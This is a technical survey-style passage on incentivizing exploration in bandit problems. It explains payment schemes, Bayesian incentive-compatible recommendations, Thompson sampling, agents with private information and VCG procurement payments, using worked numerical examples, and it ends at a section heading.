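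If every option is the favourite of at least a fraction p of agents, agents who buy what they like keep producing information about every option. An option's attributes are the same for everyone, so a traveller who buys a laptop because it is light also helps others learn about its battery.

Bad early reviews can still drive away the people an option would suit. The principal therefore offers payments for options that agents have rarely tried and would probably not choose in the next round without an incentive. Once the estimates improve enough for an option to attract the people it suits again, they keep testing it without payment, so the total payment can stay below a fixed limit no matter how many agents arrive.

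In a standard bandit problem, even the best algorithms' regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, because someone has to keep trying inferior options. When tastes vary, the people who try an option are those who like it best, so they lose nothing by choosing it.

If there are only finitely many kinds of taste, expected regret stays below a constant. Each kind of agent prefers its favourite to the next-best option by a fixed margin, so everyone chooses correctly once the estimation errors are small compared with the smallest margin. If tastes vary continuously, some agents are always nearly indifferent between two options. After t rounds, estimation errors are about 1/√t, so roughly that share of agents choose wrongly and each loses about 1/√t. The average loss in round t is therefore about 1/t, which adds up to about log T over T rounds. Chen and colleagues prove a bound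 of order N·e^(2/p) + N·log³T for N options.

The constants can be very large. If each agent has a single favourite, p cannot exceed 1/N, because every option needs its own share of agents. The term e^(2/p) is then at least about 55 with two options and 485 million with ten. Chen and colleagues replace this term with a polynomial in N and 1/p when the principal knows p or when tastes fall into discrete kinds.

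The assumption fails if one option is nobody's favourite. It also fails in the running example, where all ten agents have the same tastes.

### Total payments when agents follow averages

When agents have the same tastes, the principal has to keep paying for some trials. Wang and Huang (2018), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, calculated the cost when agents have no prior and choose the option with the highest average reward so far. To get a different option tried, the principal pays the gap between that highest average and the other option's average. Because agents need some evidence about every option, the principal first gets each one tried once at a fixed cost.

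Choices that add less regret can require larger payments. In an example from Wang and Huang, one option has a true average of 0.9 and another 0.1, but after twenty observations bad luck has reversed their observed averages. Letting an agent take the worse option requires no payment but adds 0.8 to regret, while getting the agent to take the better option requires a payment of 0.8 and adds no regret.

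Any method that keeps regret low must keep trying each inferior option until the evidence against it is strong. Over T rounds, this takes about log T/KL trials, where KL measures how easily results distinguish that option from the best one. With 10,000 rounds, that is about 450 trials for an option that succeeds 50% of the time when the best succeeds 60%, but only about 5 if the rates are 10% and 90%. Wang and Huang prove that in some problems the principal must pay roughly the true gap between the option and the best one for each of these trials, so total payments must grow at least as fast as log T.

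They also prove that total payments need not grow faster than log T. The upper confidence bound rule, for example, ranks each option by its average plus a bonus of √(2·log t/n), where n is the number of times agents have tried it. The payment cannot exceed this bonus, because the chosen option's average plus its bonus is at least as high as the best average. The largest possible payment therefore shrinks as agents try the option more. Total payments are at most about 16·log T/Δ for each inferior option, where Δ is its true gap from the best.

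The other two methods adapt standard algorithms to keep payments predictable. In one, the principal occasionally pays an agent to explore, going through the options in a fixed order instead of picking one at random. In the other, the principal lets every second agent choose freely. For each of the remaining agents, it draws a random value for each option from the beliefs about that option, then pays the agent to take the option with the highest value.

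Wang and Huang simulated nine options with average rewards from 0.1 to 0.9 over 10,000 rounds. Regret and total payments each stayed below 350 for all three methods, and the alternating method did best on both. The proven limit for the upper confidence bound rule is about 4,000 for this problem. With a million rounds, the limit would be only about 6,000, or 0.006 per agent.

*Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (Agrawal and Tulabandhula, 2020) proposes using payments to create artificial variation in tastes. In its model, agents weight attributes differently but may arrive in any order, and the principal sets payments before seeing who has arrived. Each round, the principal draws random weights for the attributes and pays for each option according to those weights. The agent then chooses as if their taste had shifted at random, so the group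 explores even if everyone's real tastes are the same. Regret grows roughly with √T, where T is the number of rounds.

Some of these payments are negative, so the principal also charges agents for choosing certain options. Agents choose after seeing the payments, so they are more likely to take an option with a bonus than one with a charge. If two options look equally good and one has a bonus of 0.1 while the other has a charge of 0.1, everyone takes the one with the bonus. Agrawal and Tulabandhula conclude that total payments grow only about as fast as √T because bonuses and charges roughly cancel out, but their calculation ignores this effect and treats the payment on each option as zero on average. When agents are often close to indifferent and the random payments stay the same size, the total cost grows in proportion to the number of agents.

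They also show that no fixed total budget is always enough, because in an unlucky or hostile sequence of arrivals, every agent could prefer one option by more than the whole budget. In their simulations on real data, paying nothing worked well, but in some synthetic problems their method consistently had lower regret.

### When payment changes the feedback

All these methods assume that agents report honestly how good an option was, even if the principal paid them to try it. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* instead assumes that paid agents may give kinder reviews, which it models as reward drift. The reported reward equals the true reward plus a bias that increases with the payment. The bias is at most ℓ times the payment for some constant ℓ, so unpaid agents give unbiased reports.

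The upper confidence bound rule limits the bias because payments shrink as evidence builds up. The payment for an option's kth trial is at most √(2·log T/k), so the bias in that report is at most ℓ times that amount. Averaged over n trials, the bias is at most 2ℓ·√(2·log T/n), which shrinks as fast as ordinary random error. If the principal instead gave every reviewer the same discount forever, the bias would never go away.

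*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* applies this approach to an infinite range of options. The principal divides the range into small regions, picks one option from each, and runs the upper confidence bound rule on these options. Regret and total payments both grow at most about as fast as T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where T is the number of agents and d is the number of dimensions along which options vary. For a million agents, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is 10,000 when d = 1 and about 32,000 when d = 2. Earlier work found that regret grows only with log T when the number of options is finite, even with biased feedback.

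These guarantees depend on the bias being proportional to the payment. If any discount, however small, made reviewers more generous, the bias would not shrink with the payments.

### A principal who knows less than the agents

So far the principal could calculate the gap between two options because it saw the same averages as the agents. *Incentivizing Exploration in Linear Bandits under Information Gap* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a principal who sees every reward but knows less than the agents about what produced it. For example, a shop may know only a product's number, while the customer also knows how the product suits their income or health. The two then make different estimates from the same results, and the shop may not know which product the customer prefers.

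The principal can still pay enough by adding a margin for its own uncertainty. Let w be the width of its confidence interval for an option, so that the true average is very likely within w of its estimate. The agent has better information, so its width is no larger than w and the two estimates differ by at most 2w. The principal scores each option as its estimate plus 2w and chooses the option with the highest score. The agent's estimate of its favourite is at most the favourite's score, which is at most the chosen option's score. The chosen option's score is at most the agent's own estimate of that option plus 4w. A payment of 4w, using the chosen option's w, is therefore enough.

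The margin shrinks as results come in, so total payments and regret both grow roughly as √T·log T. Both are proportional to the number of features the principal needs to describe the options, so a shop that identifies its products only by number pays more when it has more products.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient payment

In principal-agent bandit games, each choice produces one reward for the principal and a different one for the agent. The principal sees only its own reward and which option the agent chose. For instance, a shop knows its profit on each product but not how much the customer enjoys it.

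Suppose an agent expects rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 from three options, and the principal expects 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. The smallest payments that get the agent to choose each option are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, so the principal's net rewards are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The middle option is best for the principal and also has the highest combined reward. The same option is always best on both measures, because the principal's net reward is the combined reward minus the agent's highest expected reward, which doesn't depend on the option chosen. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to chains in which each agent pays the next. For example, a company might pay a contractor to collect data, and the contractor might pay the owners of data servers. Each level has to wait until the level below has learned well enough to respond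 reliably.

The principal can find the smallest sufficient payment by binary search. To get the agent to choose the middle option, it first offers 0.5. The agent accepts, so the smallest sufficient payment is at most 0.5. The agent then accepts 0.25 and 0.125 but refuses 0.0625. Each response halves the remaining range, which is less than 1/16,000 wide after 14 offers. The principal then pays the top of that range plus a small margin, because an exactly sufficient payment only makes the agent indifferent. With a margin of 1/10,000, it overpays by less than 2 in total over 10,000 rounds. After searching once for each option, it can subtract the payments from its own rewards and use an ordinary bandit algorithm.

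The search assumes that the required payment does not change between rounds. Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, consider an agent who is also learning and who chooses by adding the payment for each option to its average reward so far. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a new result can move an average of five earlier results by up to 0.17, so a payment that worked in one round may fail in the next. After a thousand results, a new one can move the average by at most 0.001. The principal therefore keeps paying for some trials of options that already look bad, which keeps the agent's estimates stable and makes later searches reliable.

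If an agent sometimes explores at random, a single random refusal can permanently send a binary search into the wrong half of the range. The principal therefore has to repeat the search several times, test the payments it finds, and use the median result to decide which options to keep. Liu and Ratliff assume that the chance of random exploration falls over time, roughly as 1/√t.

### Agents who arrive in any order

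When the same agent returns every round, the principal has only one set of preferences to learn. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) studies several types of agent who arrive in any order, when the principal cannot tell which type has come. The principal knows its own reward from each option and can pay for only one option per round. If it does not know how each type responds to payments, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, whatever method it uses.

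One example has only two types of agent and three options, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the principal. Without payments, 40% of agents choose the worthless option and 60% choose the one worth 0.5. Both types would switch to the best option for a payment of about 0.7, but at the exact payment that leaves them indifferent, the 40% switch and the 60% do not.

Let Δ be this payment, which lies between 0.70 and 0.71. A payment below Δ changes nobody's choice, and the principal earns 0.3 a round. Paying slightly more than Δ gets everyone to switch, but the principal then earns at most 0.3 because it pays the 60% as well. Paying exactly Δ earns about 0.42. Binary search gets closer to Δ but may never reach it, and adding the safety margin that worked for one agent now lowers the principal's earnings by about 0.12 a round.

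The proof of this result covers only a principal who can pay for one option at a time. In this example, a principal who could pay for two would avoid the problem by paying slightly more than Δ for the best option and twice that excess for the option worth 0.5. The 60% would then stay, the 40% would switch, and the principal would earn almost 0.42.

Regret can grow more slowly than T if the principal knows how each type would respond to every payment, even if it never learns which type has arrived. Regret can also grow more slowly than T if small changes in payment cause only small changes in the probability of each choice, which is plausible if people's preferences vary a little at random from day to day. Suppose that changing a payment by ε changes the choice probabilities by at most L·ε. The principal can test payments on a grid with spacing ε, which adds regret of about L·ε·T because the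 best payment may lie between grid points. With N options, comparing the roughly N/ε payments adds regret of about √(N·T/ε). Choosing ε to balance these two terms gives regret of about L^(1/3)·N^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and Liu and colleagues prove that no method does substantially better.

The table omits logarithms that depend only on T. N is the number of options and M the number of types of agent. The last column shows only the part that depends on T, for a million rounds.

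| Agents | Regret of the best known method | T part for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent who knows its rewards | √(N·T) | 1,000 |
| One agent who is learning its rewards | √(N·T) | 1,000 |
| One agent who knows its rewards and sometimes explores | √(N·T) | 1,000 |
| One agent who is learning and sometimes explores | N^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Several types in any order, responses known | smaller of √(M·T·log N) and M·√T | 1,000 |
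| Several types in any order, smooth responses | L^(1/3)·N^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Several types in any order, abrupt and unknown responses | proportional to T | 1,000,000 |

The first four rows compare the principal with someone who always knows the smallest sufficient payment at that moment. The last three compare it with the best single payment offer used in every round, so the two groups of figures measure different things. Earlier work studied agents who know their rewards and sometimes explore, and gave a guarantee of about T^(11/12), or 316,000 for a million rounds, which Liu and Ratliff later improved.

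### Agents who refuse in order to get better offers

Binary search works only if a refusal means the offer was too low. Suppose an agent who would accept 0.1 expects to deal with the principal for a thousand rounds. It can refuse 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, accept 0.9375, and keep answering as if it needed 0.9. Each refusal costs it less than 0.8, but it then gains 0.8 in every later paid round. All the search methods above assume that agents consider only the present round.

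One remedy is to delay the effects of an agent's current behaviour. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies an agent who discounts future rewards and may lie about its private information to influence what the principal learns. The paper's delaying scheme makes the agent act almost as if it were myopic, and the principal's regret provably grows only at about the rate √T. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values a reward fifty rounds away at about half a percent of one now, so delay weakens its motive to mislead. More patient agents require longer delays, and delay doesn't deter agents who don't discount at all.

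Shi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents*, consider agents who only want the highest total reward. They propose a rule called "take-or-ban", which the principal announces at the start. Whenever the principal wants an agent to try an option, it offers a payment of 1, the highest reward any option can give. An agent who refuses once gets no more offers but can still choose options for their ordinary rewards.

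Accepting is then never worse than refusing. Suppose an agent has a plan that begins by refusing the offer. If it accepts instead and starts its plan one round later, it misses only the last round of the plan, which is worth at most 1, and the payment alone makes up for that. The agent doesn't need to know how long the process will last or what the principal will do next.

A payment of 1 is ten times the compensating payment in the running example, so the principal can afford the rule only if it needs few paid trials. Shi and colleagues reduce the number by paying nothing in the first half of the available time. Agents who want high total rewards have to explore for themselves during that period, and the principal can observe their choices and results for free. The principal wants to find the option with the highest average value across all the agents, such as the best radio channel for a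 telephone company's customers in an area.

An agent quickly abandons options that clearly don't suit it. As in the earlier calculation, it may try an option with a 10% success rate only about five times in 10,000 rounds if another succeeds 90% of the time. The principal learns little about that agent from five results, but a thousand such agents would produce 5,000, enough to estimate their average success rate with the option to within about one percentage point. With enough agents, the principal has to pay for almost no further trials.

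The threat of a ban is believable only if the principal can recognise returning agents and is willing to lose them. A customer who can open a new account has little to fear from a ban. Each ban also makes the principal's task harder, because the principal needs information from every agent to estimate the average across all of them. If agents expect the principal to relent, refusing may become worthwhile again.

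## Getting agents to explore by recommendation, without payment

A principal who cannot or would rather not pay can still get some agents to explore by controlling what they know. If the principal keeps the results private and sends each agent only a recommendation, the agent can sometimes infer from it that an option is worth taking even though it looked worse at the start. Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced this idea in 2014 and found the best policy for two options with noiseless rewards. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* extends the idea to noisy rewards and more than two options.

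That paper also gives reasons not to pay agents. Payments change who takes part. A medical trial that pays patients may attract poorer ones, and a discount on a new service may attract customers who care most about price, so the results may not hold for other people. Money may also not make up for a bad outcome, such as harm from a treatment. Advice without supporting evidence would fit medical trials, because their organisers already try to keep interim results from patients and doctors, who might otherwise become biased towards the treatment that is ahead.

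### What a recommendation implies

Advice works only if it meets the obedience constraint, which makes it Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC). Let option 1 be the one that looks better at the start, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two options' true average rewards. Multiplying the constraint by the probability of the recommendation gives

E[(μ₂ − μ₁) · 1(principal recommends option 2)] ≥ 0,

where 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In some cases the principal recommends option 2 because its private results favour that option, and the agent gains by following. In other cases the principal is exploring, and the agent loses on average. The constraint holds if the gains, weighted by their probabilities, at least cover the losses.

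With two options, the principal needs to check only this constraint. Option 1 is better on average before any advice, so if option 2 is at least as good whenever the principal recommends it, option 1 must be better on average in the remaining cases.

Messages longer than a recommendation would not help, because the principal could work out which option the agent would choose after reading one and recommend that option instead. This argument requires the principal to know everything the agent knows.

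### Trying both options within three agents

Suppose option 1's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while option 2 has a 0.4 chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays 0. Each option pays the same every time. If results are public, there is a 0.6 chance that nobody ever tries option 2, as noted earlier. In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) adapt the 2014 scheme to this case so that the first three agents try both options between them.

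Agent 1 takes option 1 because its expected reward is 0.5, against 0.4 for option 2. Only the principal sees the reward agent 1 gets. The principal recommends option 2 to agent 2 if that reward was at most 0.8, and option 1 otherwise. Agent 2 knows this rule but not the reward, so when option 2 is recommended, agent 2 learns only that option 1's reward was between 0 and 0.8. The average reward in that range is 0.4, the same as option 2's expected reward, so agent 2 has no reason to reject the recommendation. No policy can send agent 2 to option 2 more often, because a higher cut-off would make option 1 the better choice.

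If agent 2 took option 1, the principal sends agent 3 to the untried option 2. If agent 2 tried option 2, agent 3 gets whichever option turned out better. Agent 3 can therefore hear "option 2" in two cases. With probability 0.2, option 1 paid more than 0.8 and the principal is exploring, so the agent loses 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. With probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, option 2 has already paid 1, so the agent gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on average. The weighted total is 0.32 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.092, so the agent follows the advice.

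| Agent | Advice | When the principal gives it | Option 1 then expected to pay | Option 2 then expected to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Option 1 | Always | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Option 1 | Option 1 paid more than 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Option 2 | Option 1 paid at most 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Option 1 | Option 2 paid 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | Option 2 | Option 2 paid 1 or is untried | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 4 onwards | Option 1 | Option 2 paid 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
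| 4 onwards | Option 2 | Option 2 paid 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the first recommendation of option 2 leaves the agent indifferent. Chakarov and colleagues lower the cut-off to 0.799, which makes option 2 better by 0.0005.

Ten agents who follow this advice expect 6.49 in total, compared with 6.10 if they could see all earlier results and 7 if they knew the better option from the start. Expected regret under this advice is about 0.51 however many agents arrive. If earlier results are public, every agent from the third onwards expects 0.07 less than the best option would give, so regret grows with each new agent.

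*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* presents BIC advice as fair because no agent expects less than they would get by ignoring it and taking the option that looked best at the start. That is true here, where agent 2 expects 0.5 and agent 3 expects 0.59. But if the results were public, agent 2 would expect 0.58 and agent 3 0.63. Exploring this way makes the early agents worse off, because they don't see information that would have helped them.

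Advice works more slowly when option 2 looks worse. If option 2 has only a 0.1 chance of paying 1, the principal can send agent 2 there only when option 1 paid at most 0.2. This cutoff rises to about 0.31 for agent 3 and 0.41 for agent 4, and the principal can't be sure of getting option 2 tried until agent 13. The cutoff rises because an earlier trial may have succeeded, which makes the next recommendation of option 2 more believable.

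### Hiding a trial at random

A cut-off is simple when one trial reveals an option's exact value. For noisy rewards, *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* hides exploration by assigning it to randomly chosen agents. The principal first collects some results for option 1 and works out which option now has the higher posterior mean. It then divides the following agents into groups of L and recommends option 2 to one randomly chosen agent in each group. It recommends the option with the higher posterior mean to the rest. An agent who is recommended option 2 can't tell whether the principal picked them at random or option 1 had disappointing results.

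Let g be option 1's lead in prior mean. Let G be the average amount by which option 2 is ahead after the first results, counting zero when it is behind. When option 2 is ahead, every agent in the group gets it, which contributes G to the obedience constraint. When option 2 is behind, only one agent in L gets it. The average amount by which it is behind, again counting zero otherwise, is G + g, so exploration subtracts (G + g)/L. The advice is BIC if G is at least (G + g)/L, or

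L ≥ 1 + g/G.

In the three-agent example, g is 0.1. Option 1's reward is below 0.4 with probability 0.4, and in that case option 2's expected reward is higher by 0.2 on average, so G is 0.08. L must then be at least 2.25, so groups of three are enough.

The cut-off rule gets option 2 tried sooner because it explores first in the cases where agents have the least to lose. Random hiding sometimes sends an agent to option 2 even when option 1 is excellent, but it works with noisy rewards, and the principal can repeat it to collect as many results as it wants. The groups don't have to get larger over time, because agents never see what happened to earlier groups.

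### When advice cannot work

If no results from option 1 could make option 2 look better, G is zero and no group is large enough. Slivkins states the exact condition for two options, which is a positive probability that option 2 has the higher posterior mean after some number of trials of option 1. If the two values are independent, option 1's true average must have some chance of being below option 2's prior mean.

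The condition is necessary because, until some agent tries option 2, the principal has results only for option 1. If no such results could make option 2 look better than option 1, then option 2 also looks no better on average over the cases in which the principal recommends it. The first agent to get that recommendation therefore has no reason to follow it, and neither does any later agent.

The running example fails this test. The familiar option always pays 0.5, so the principal learns nothing new from the first agent, and no recommendation can get the new option tried.

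If agents have a small doubt about the familiar option, recommendations can get them to explore, but only slowly. Suppose the familiar option has a 1% chance of always paying 0 and otherwise always pays 0.5. Then G is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 and g is 0.095, so the principal can hide one trial among 25 agents. If the chance is 0.1%, the principal needs groups of 250. Groups that large are hardly a problem for an online shop with a million customers, but a principal with ten agents would have to pay them to explore.

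Uncertainty about option 1 is also not enough if bad news about it lowers expectations for option 2 by the same amount. Suppose two hotels share a beach, and guests are uncertain only about the beach. A disappointing stay at one hotel lowers expectations for both equally, so it gives nobody a reason to switch.

### Turning any bandit algorithm into advice

Once hidden trials are possible, the principal can use them to run any exploration plan. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* gives a black-box reduction that converts any bandit algorithm into BIC advice without changing how the algorithm works.

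The principal first collects k results for every option, taking the options in order of prior mean and hiding the trials of each among recommendations of the best option so far. It then divides the remaining agents into groups of L and picks one agent at random from each. It recommends the algorithm's next choice to that agent, and the algorithm learns only from these agents' rewards. It recommends the option with the highest posterior mean to the other L − 1 agents. The time-expanded policies of the payment model also moved their plan forward only in some rounds, but the principal paid for those rounds. Here agents follow the exploratory recommendation without payment because it is hidden among the others in the group.

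The method requires every option to have some chance of coming out ahead. Suppose that, after enough results, each option leads all the others by at least τ with a probability of at least ρ. The advice is then BIC if k is large enough and

L ≥ 2 + (E[max μ] − lowest prior mean)/(τρ),

where E[max μ] is the expected value of the best option. In the three-agent example, E[max μ] is 0.7, the lowest prior mean is 0.4, and τ and ρ can both be 0.2. Groups of ten are therefore enough.

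Let R(n) be the algorithm's own Bayesian regret over n rounds. Over T rounds, the advice has regret of at most L·R(T/L), plus a fixed amount for the initial trials. If R(n) grows as √n, the first term is √L times the algorithm's own regret over T rounds. This factor is about 3 for groups of ten and 16 for groups of 250. The regret still grows as √T, but the factor depends on the prior and can be arbitrarily large.

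The reduction also lets a principal learn things that agents have no interest in finding out. For example, a regulator might want to identify the worst product in order to ban it. Customers would never choose to keep testing bad products, but an algorithm designed to find the worst one could get them to do so through hidden trials.

The reduction needs the exact prior to compute posterior means, but the same paper gives another algorithm that uses plain averages of past rewards. For this algorithm, the principal only needs to know the lowest prior mean to within a factor of two and to make the number and spacing of trials large enough. Agents can have different priors if they agree on which options look better at the start and each prior satisfies the algorithm's conditions. The algorithm's regret grows roughly as √T. In the 2014 work, regret for noisy rewards grew faster, at about T^(2/3),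 because the schedule of trials was fixed in advance instead of dropping options as they fell behind.

### Thompson sampling and the price of incentives

*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) studies how much performance a principal must give up to make its advice Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC). Sellke and Slivkins show that the loss can be confined to an initial phase, after which the principal can run a standard algorithm unchanged, so the BIC requirement need not multiply regret throughout the process.

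The algorithm is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. It draws a random value for each option from the current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, as Wang and Huang's alternating payment method did in every second round. It therefore chooses each option with the probability that this option is best, given the results so far.

Thompson sampling is BIC if the principal already has about

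log(1/δ)/ε²

results for each option, up to a constant factor. To find ε, take any pair of options and calculate the average amount by which one beats the other, counting zero when it loses; ε is the smallest such average. δ is the smallest probability, over all the options, that an option is the best.

If the principal knew every option's value, it would recommend the best one and agents would want to follow. The average advantage of the best option over any alternative is at least ε. With N results per option, the principal's estimates are typically off by about 1/√N. When this error is small compared with ε, agents still have good reason to follow the recommendation. The logarithm accounts for options that are rarely the best, for which large errors matter more. Sellke and Slivkins prove that once Thompson sampling is BIC, it stays BIC as more results come in. If all options have the same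 prior mean, Thompson sampling is BIC from the first round.

The principal must fix the time of the switch in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough results, the timing could reveal which options had done well.

When the options' priors come from a fixed, finite set, the number of initial results needed per option grows at most linearly with the number of options. It grows only logarithmically when each option either succeeds or fails and beliefs are of limited strength. Collecting these results can take far longer, because agents have to accept every trial. Sellke and Slivkins speed this up with the effect from the three-agent example, where a possible success makes the next recommendation more believable. In each phase, their algorithm raises the chance that it has already tried an option by a constant factor.

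They also prove a lower limit on the number of agents needed. Suppose the principal wants to be sure that a given option gets tried, and compare that option with a fixed alternative, which can be a random pick among other options. The principal must recommend the option at least once even when it is worse than the alternative, and over T rounds can recommend it at most T times when it is better. Agents will therefore obey only if T times the option's average advantage is at least as large as its average disadvantage, where the advantage counts as zero when the option is worse and the disadvantage counts as zero when it is better.

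This limit can grow exponentially with the number of options. Suppose each existing option is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8, while a new one is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.4. An agent sent to the new option could instead pick an existing one at random, which is worth 0.5 on average. The new option is better than a random pick only if most of the existing options are worth 0.2. To be sure that an agent tries the new option, the principal needs at least 39 agents when there are ten existing options and almost 100,000 when there are a hundred.

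The principal would lose very little by leaving such an option out. With a hundred existing options, the new one is the best only if all of them are worth 0.2, which has a one in 2^100 chance. Sellke and Slivkins prove that the number of agents grows exponentially when some option's highest possible value is below the highest prior mean in the set. When every option has some chance of exceeding that mean, the number grows only polynomially, and an improved algorithm makes the growth linear.

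Strong beliefs are a more serious obstacle. Suppose people believe that one option succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. If each belief carries the weight of ten past results, the limit is 11 agents, and if each carries the weight of a hundred, it is about 4,000. In general, the limit grows exponentially with the weight of the beliefs, but only polynomially if just one option is well known. A principal can therefore use advice much more easily to introduce a new product alongside an established one than to reopen a comparison between two established ones.

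### Options that share features

These results assume that the options' values are independent, so trying one gives no information about the others. In a linear model, each option is described by d numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights that are the same for all options. Thompson sampling is again BIC after enough initial exploration, under mild conditions, but earlier work by Sellke showed that this initial stage can take a number of rounds exponential in d.

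*Geometry Meets Incentives* proves that the number is only polynomial in d if the options form a solid ball, meaning every combination of features up to a fixed overall size. In Sellke's bad case, the set of options had corners, and the option that looked best at the start was one of them. A little new information doesn't change which corner looks best, so agents keep choosing the same one. On a ball, almost any new information slightly changes which option looks best, and the principal can use this to lead agents in directions nobody has tried.

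The principal starts with a recommendation that leans very slightly towards an untried direction. The results of following it reveal a little about that direction, so agents will believe a recommendation that leans further. Each repetition at least doubles the lean. The starting lean may be exponentially small in d, but the number of doublings needed grows only with the logarithm of its inverse.

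This result requires a known prior that leaves some doubt in every direction. The authors expect it to extend to other smooth sets of options. A drinks company that can vary sweetness and acidity continuously is closer to this model than a shop with a fixed list of cameras, because the shop can't move smoothly from one option to the next.

### When agents know more than the principal thinks

All the schemes so far work because the principal knows everything an agent knows. In practice, customers may have heard about a product from friends, or drivers may have heard a traffic report. Chakarov and colleagues relax this assumption in the three-agent example by letting each agent privately see all earlier results with probability one half.

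If option 1 paid 0.6, an informed agent will refuse option 2, which is worth only 0.4 to them. The principal doesn't know who is informed, so it can't recommend option 2 in a way that every agent would follow. If it makes only recommendations that are BIC for everyone, option 2 stays untried whenever option 1 paid more than 0.4, as it would if all results were public.

The principal can do better by accepting that some agents will refuse. It keeps recommending option 2 as before. Informed agents ignore the recommendation, but eventually an uninformed agent follows it. Because half the agents are uninformed, this takes a limited number of attempts on average, however many agents arrive. If every agent sees the results, no message gets them to explore. If the principal can tell who is informed, it can give those agents the option that looks best to them and use the original scheme on the others.

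Later agents don't know what private information earlier agents had, so they may be unable to assign probabilities to what those agents did. Chakarov and colleagues therefore assume only that an agent avoids dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every case the agent considers possible and better in at least one.

This weaker assumption also covers ties. Suppose option 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and option 2's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Both have an expected value of 0.5, so the principal can't count on agent 1 choosing either one. It can still get option 2 tried by sending agent 2 a number. If agent 1 took option 2, the number is the reward agent 1 got. Otherwise, it is a random number between 0.5 and 1. When agent 2 sees a number above 0.5, option 2 is either better than option 1 or equally good on average, so taking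 option 1 would be unreasonable.

Giving agents this much freedom sometimes makes learning impossible. In another example, there are two possible priors. Under one, option 1 yields 0 and option 2 yields 0.5, and under the other these values are reversed. Option 3 is equally likely to yield 0.25 or 0.55 under both. If agents follow any reasonable advice, the principal finds the best option within two trials. But agents who don't know which prior is right could reasonably choose option 3 every time, and nothing the principal tells them would make this choice dominated. With probability 1/2, they would get 0.25 every time, even though another option yields 0.5.

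Agents who won't switch options for a small gain can also block exploration. Suppose option 1's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, option 2's is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.525, and agents ignore differences in expected reward of up to 0.1. The expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.4875, so the agents might all take option 2, and the principal would never learn whether option 1's reward is 1.

The principal also has to keep to its announced rule. In the three-agent example, when option 1's reward is above 0.8, the principal has to wait for agent 3 before it explores. It has a reason to break this rule, because exploring with agent 2 would give up the same expected reward and let one more agent use the result. If agent 2 expects this, a recommendation of option 2 gives it no information about option 1, and it goes back to comparing the expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.4.

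A principal can rely less on agents' reasoning by showing them evidence, so that they don't have to work out what a bare recommendation implies. Slivkins describes work by Immorlica and colleagues in which the principal shows each agent a selected part of the past results and withholds the rest. The analysis then needs assumptions only about how agents respond to a fixed set of data, and regret is still close to the best possible.

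## VCG payments for agents who know their own costs

Advice works on people who will enjoy the option they choose, but a contractor who tests a product for somebody else gains nothing from a good result. The principal therefore has to cover the cost of the test, which often only the contractor knows. When several agents could run the test, the principal can ask each one for its cost and set payments so that each does best by answering truthfully. Economists call these VCG payments, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed them in separate papers between 1961 and 1973.

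### Scores and critical payments

The principal first has to know how much a trial is worth to it, including the information gained. If a contractor tests the new option before any of the ten agents in the running example choose, each agent expects a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the test is worth 2 to a principal who counts all their rewards. The value can also include anything the trial produces directly. This section assumes that the principal knows this value, and the next section covers principals who still have to estimate it.

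*Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) describes the rule for a platform that buys a service, such as reserve power for an electricity grid, from producers with private costs. Each agent reports a cost, and its score is its value to the principal minus that reported cost. Hiring nobody scores zero, so the principal hires the agent with the highest score unless every score is negative.

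Let v be the value of an agent's trial, and let H be the best rival's score, or zero if no rival scores above zero. If the agent wins, it receives its critical payment,

v − H,

which is the highest cost it could have reported and still won. Losing agents receive nothing.

Suppose agent 1's trial is worth 0.8 to the principal and costs the agent 0.3, while agent 2's trial is worth 0.7 and costs 0.4. They might be offering to test different options, or the same option with different care. If both report their costs honestly, their scores (value minus cost) are 0.5 and 0.3. Agent 1 wins and receives the value of its trial minus agent 2's score, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, for a profit of 0.2.

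The agent with the lowest cost doesn't always win. If agent 2's cost were 0.25, it would be cheaper than agent 1 but would still lose, because its score of 0.45 would be lower. When all the trials have the same value, the agent with the lowest report wins and the payment equals the second-lowest report. Under this rule, neither of the two agents naming their prices in the earlier case would have to guess what the other will ask.

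### Why honest reports are best

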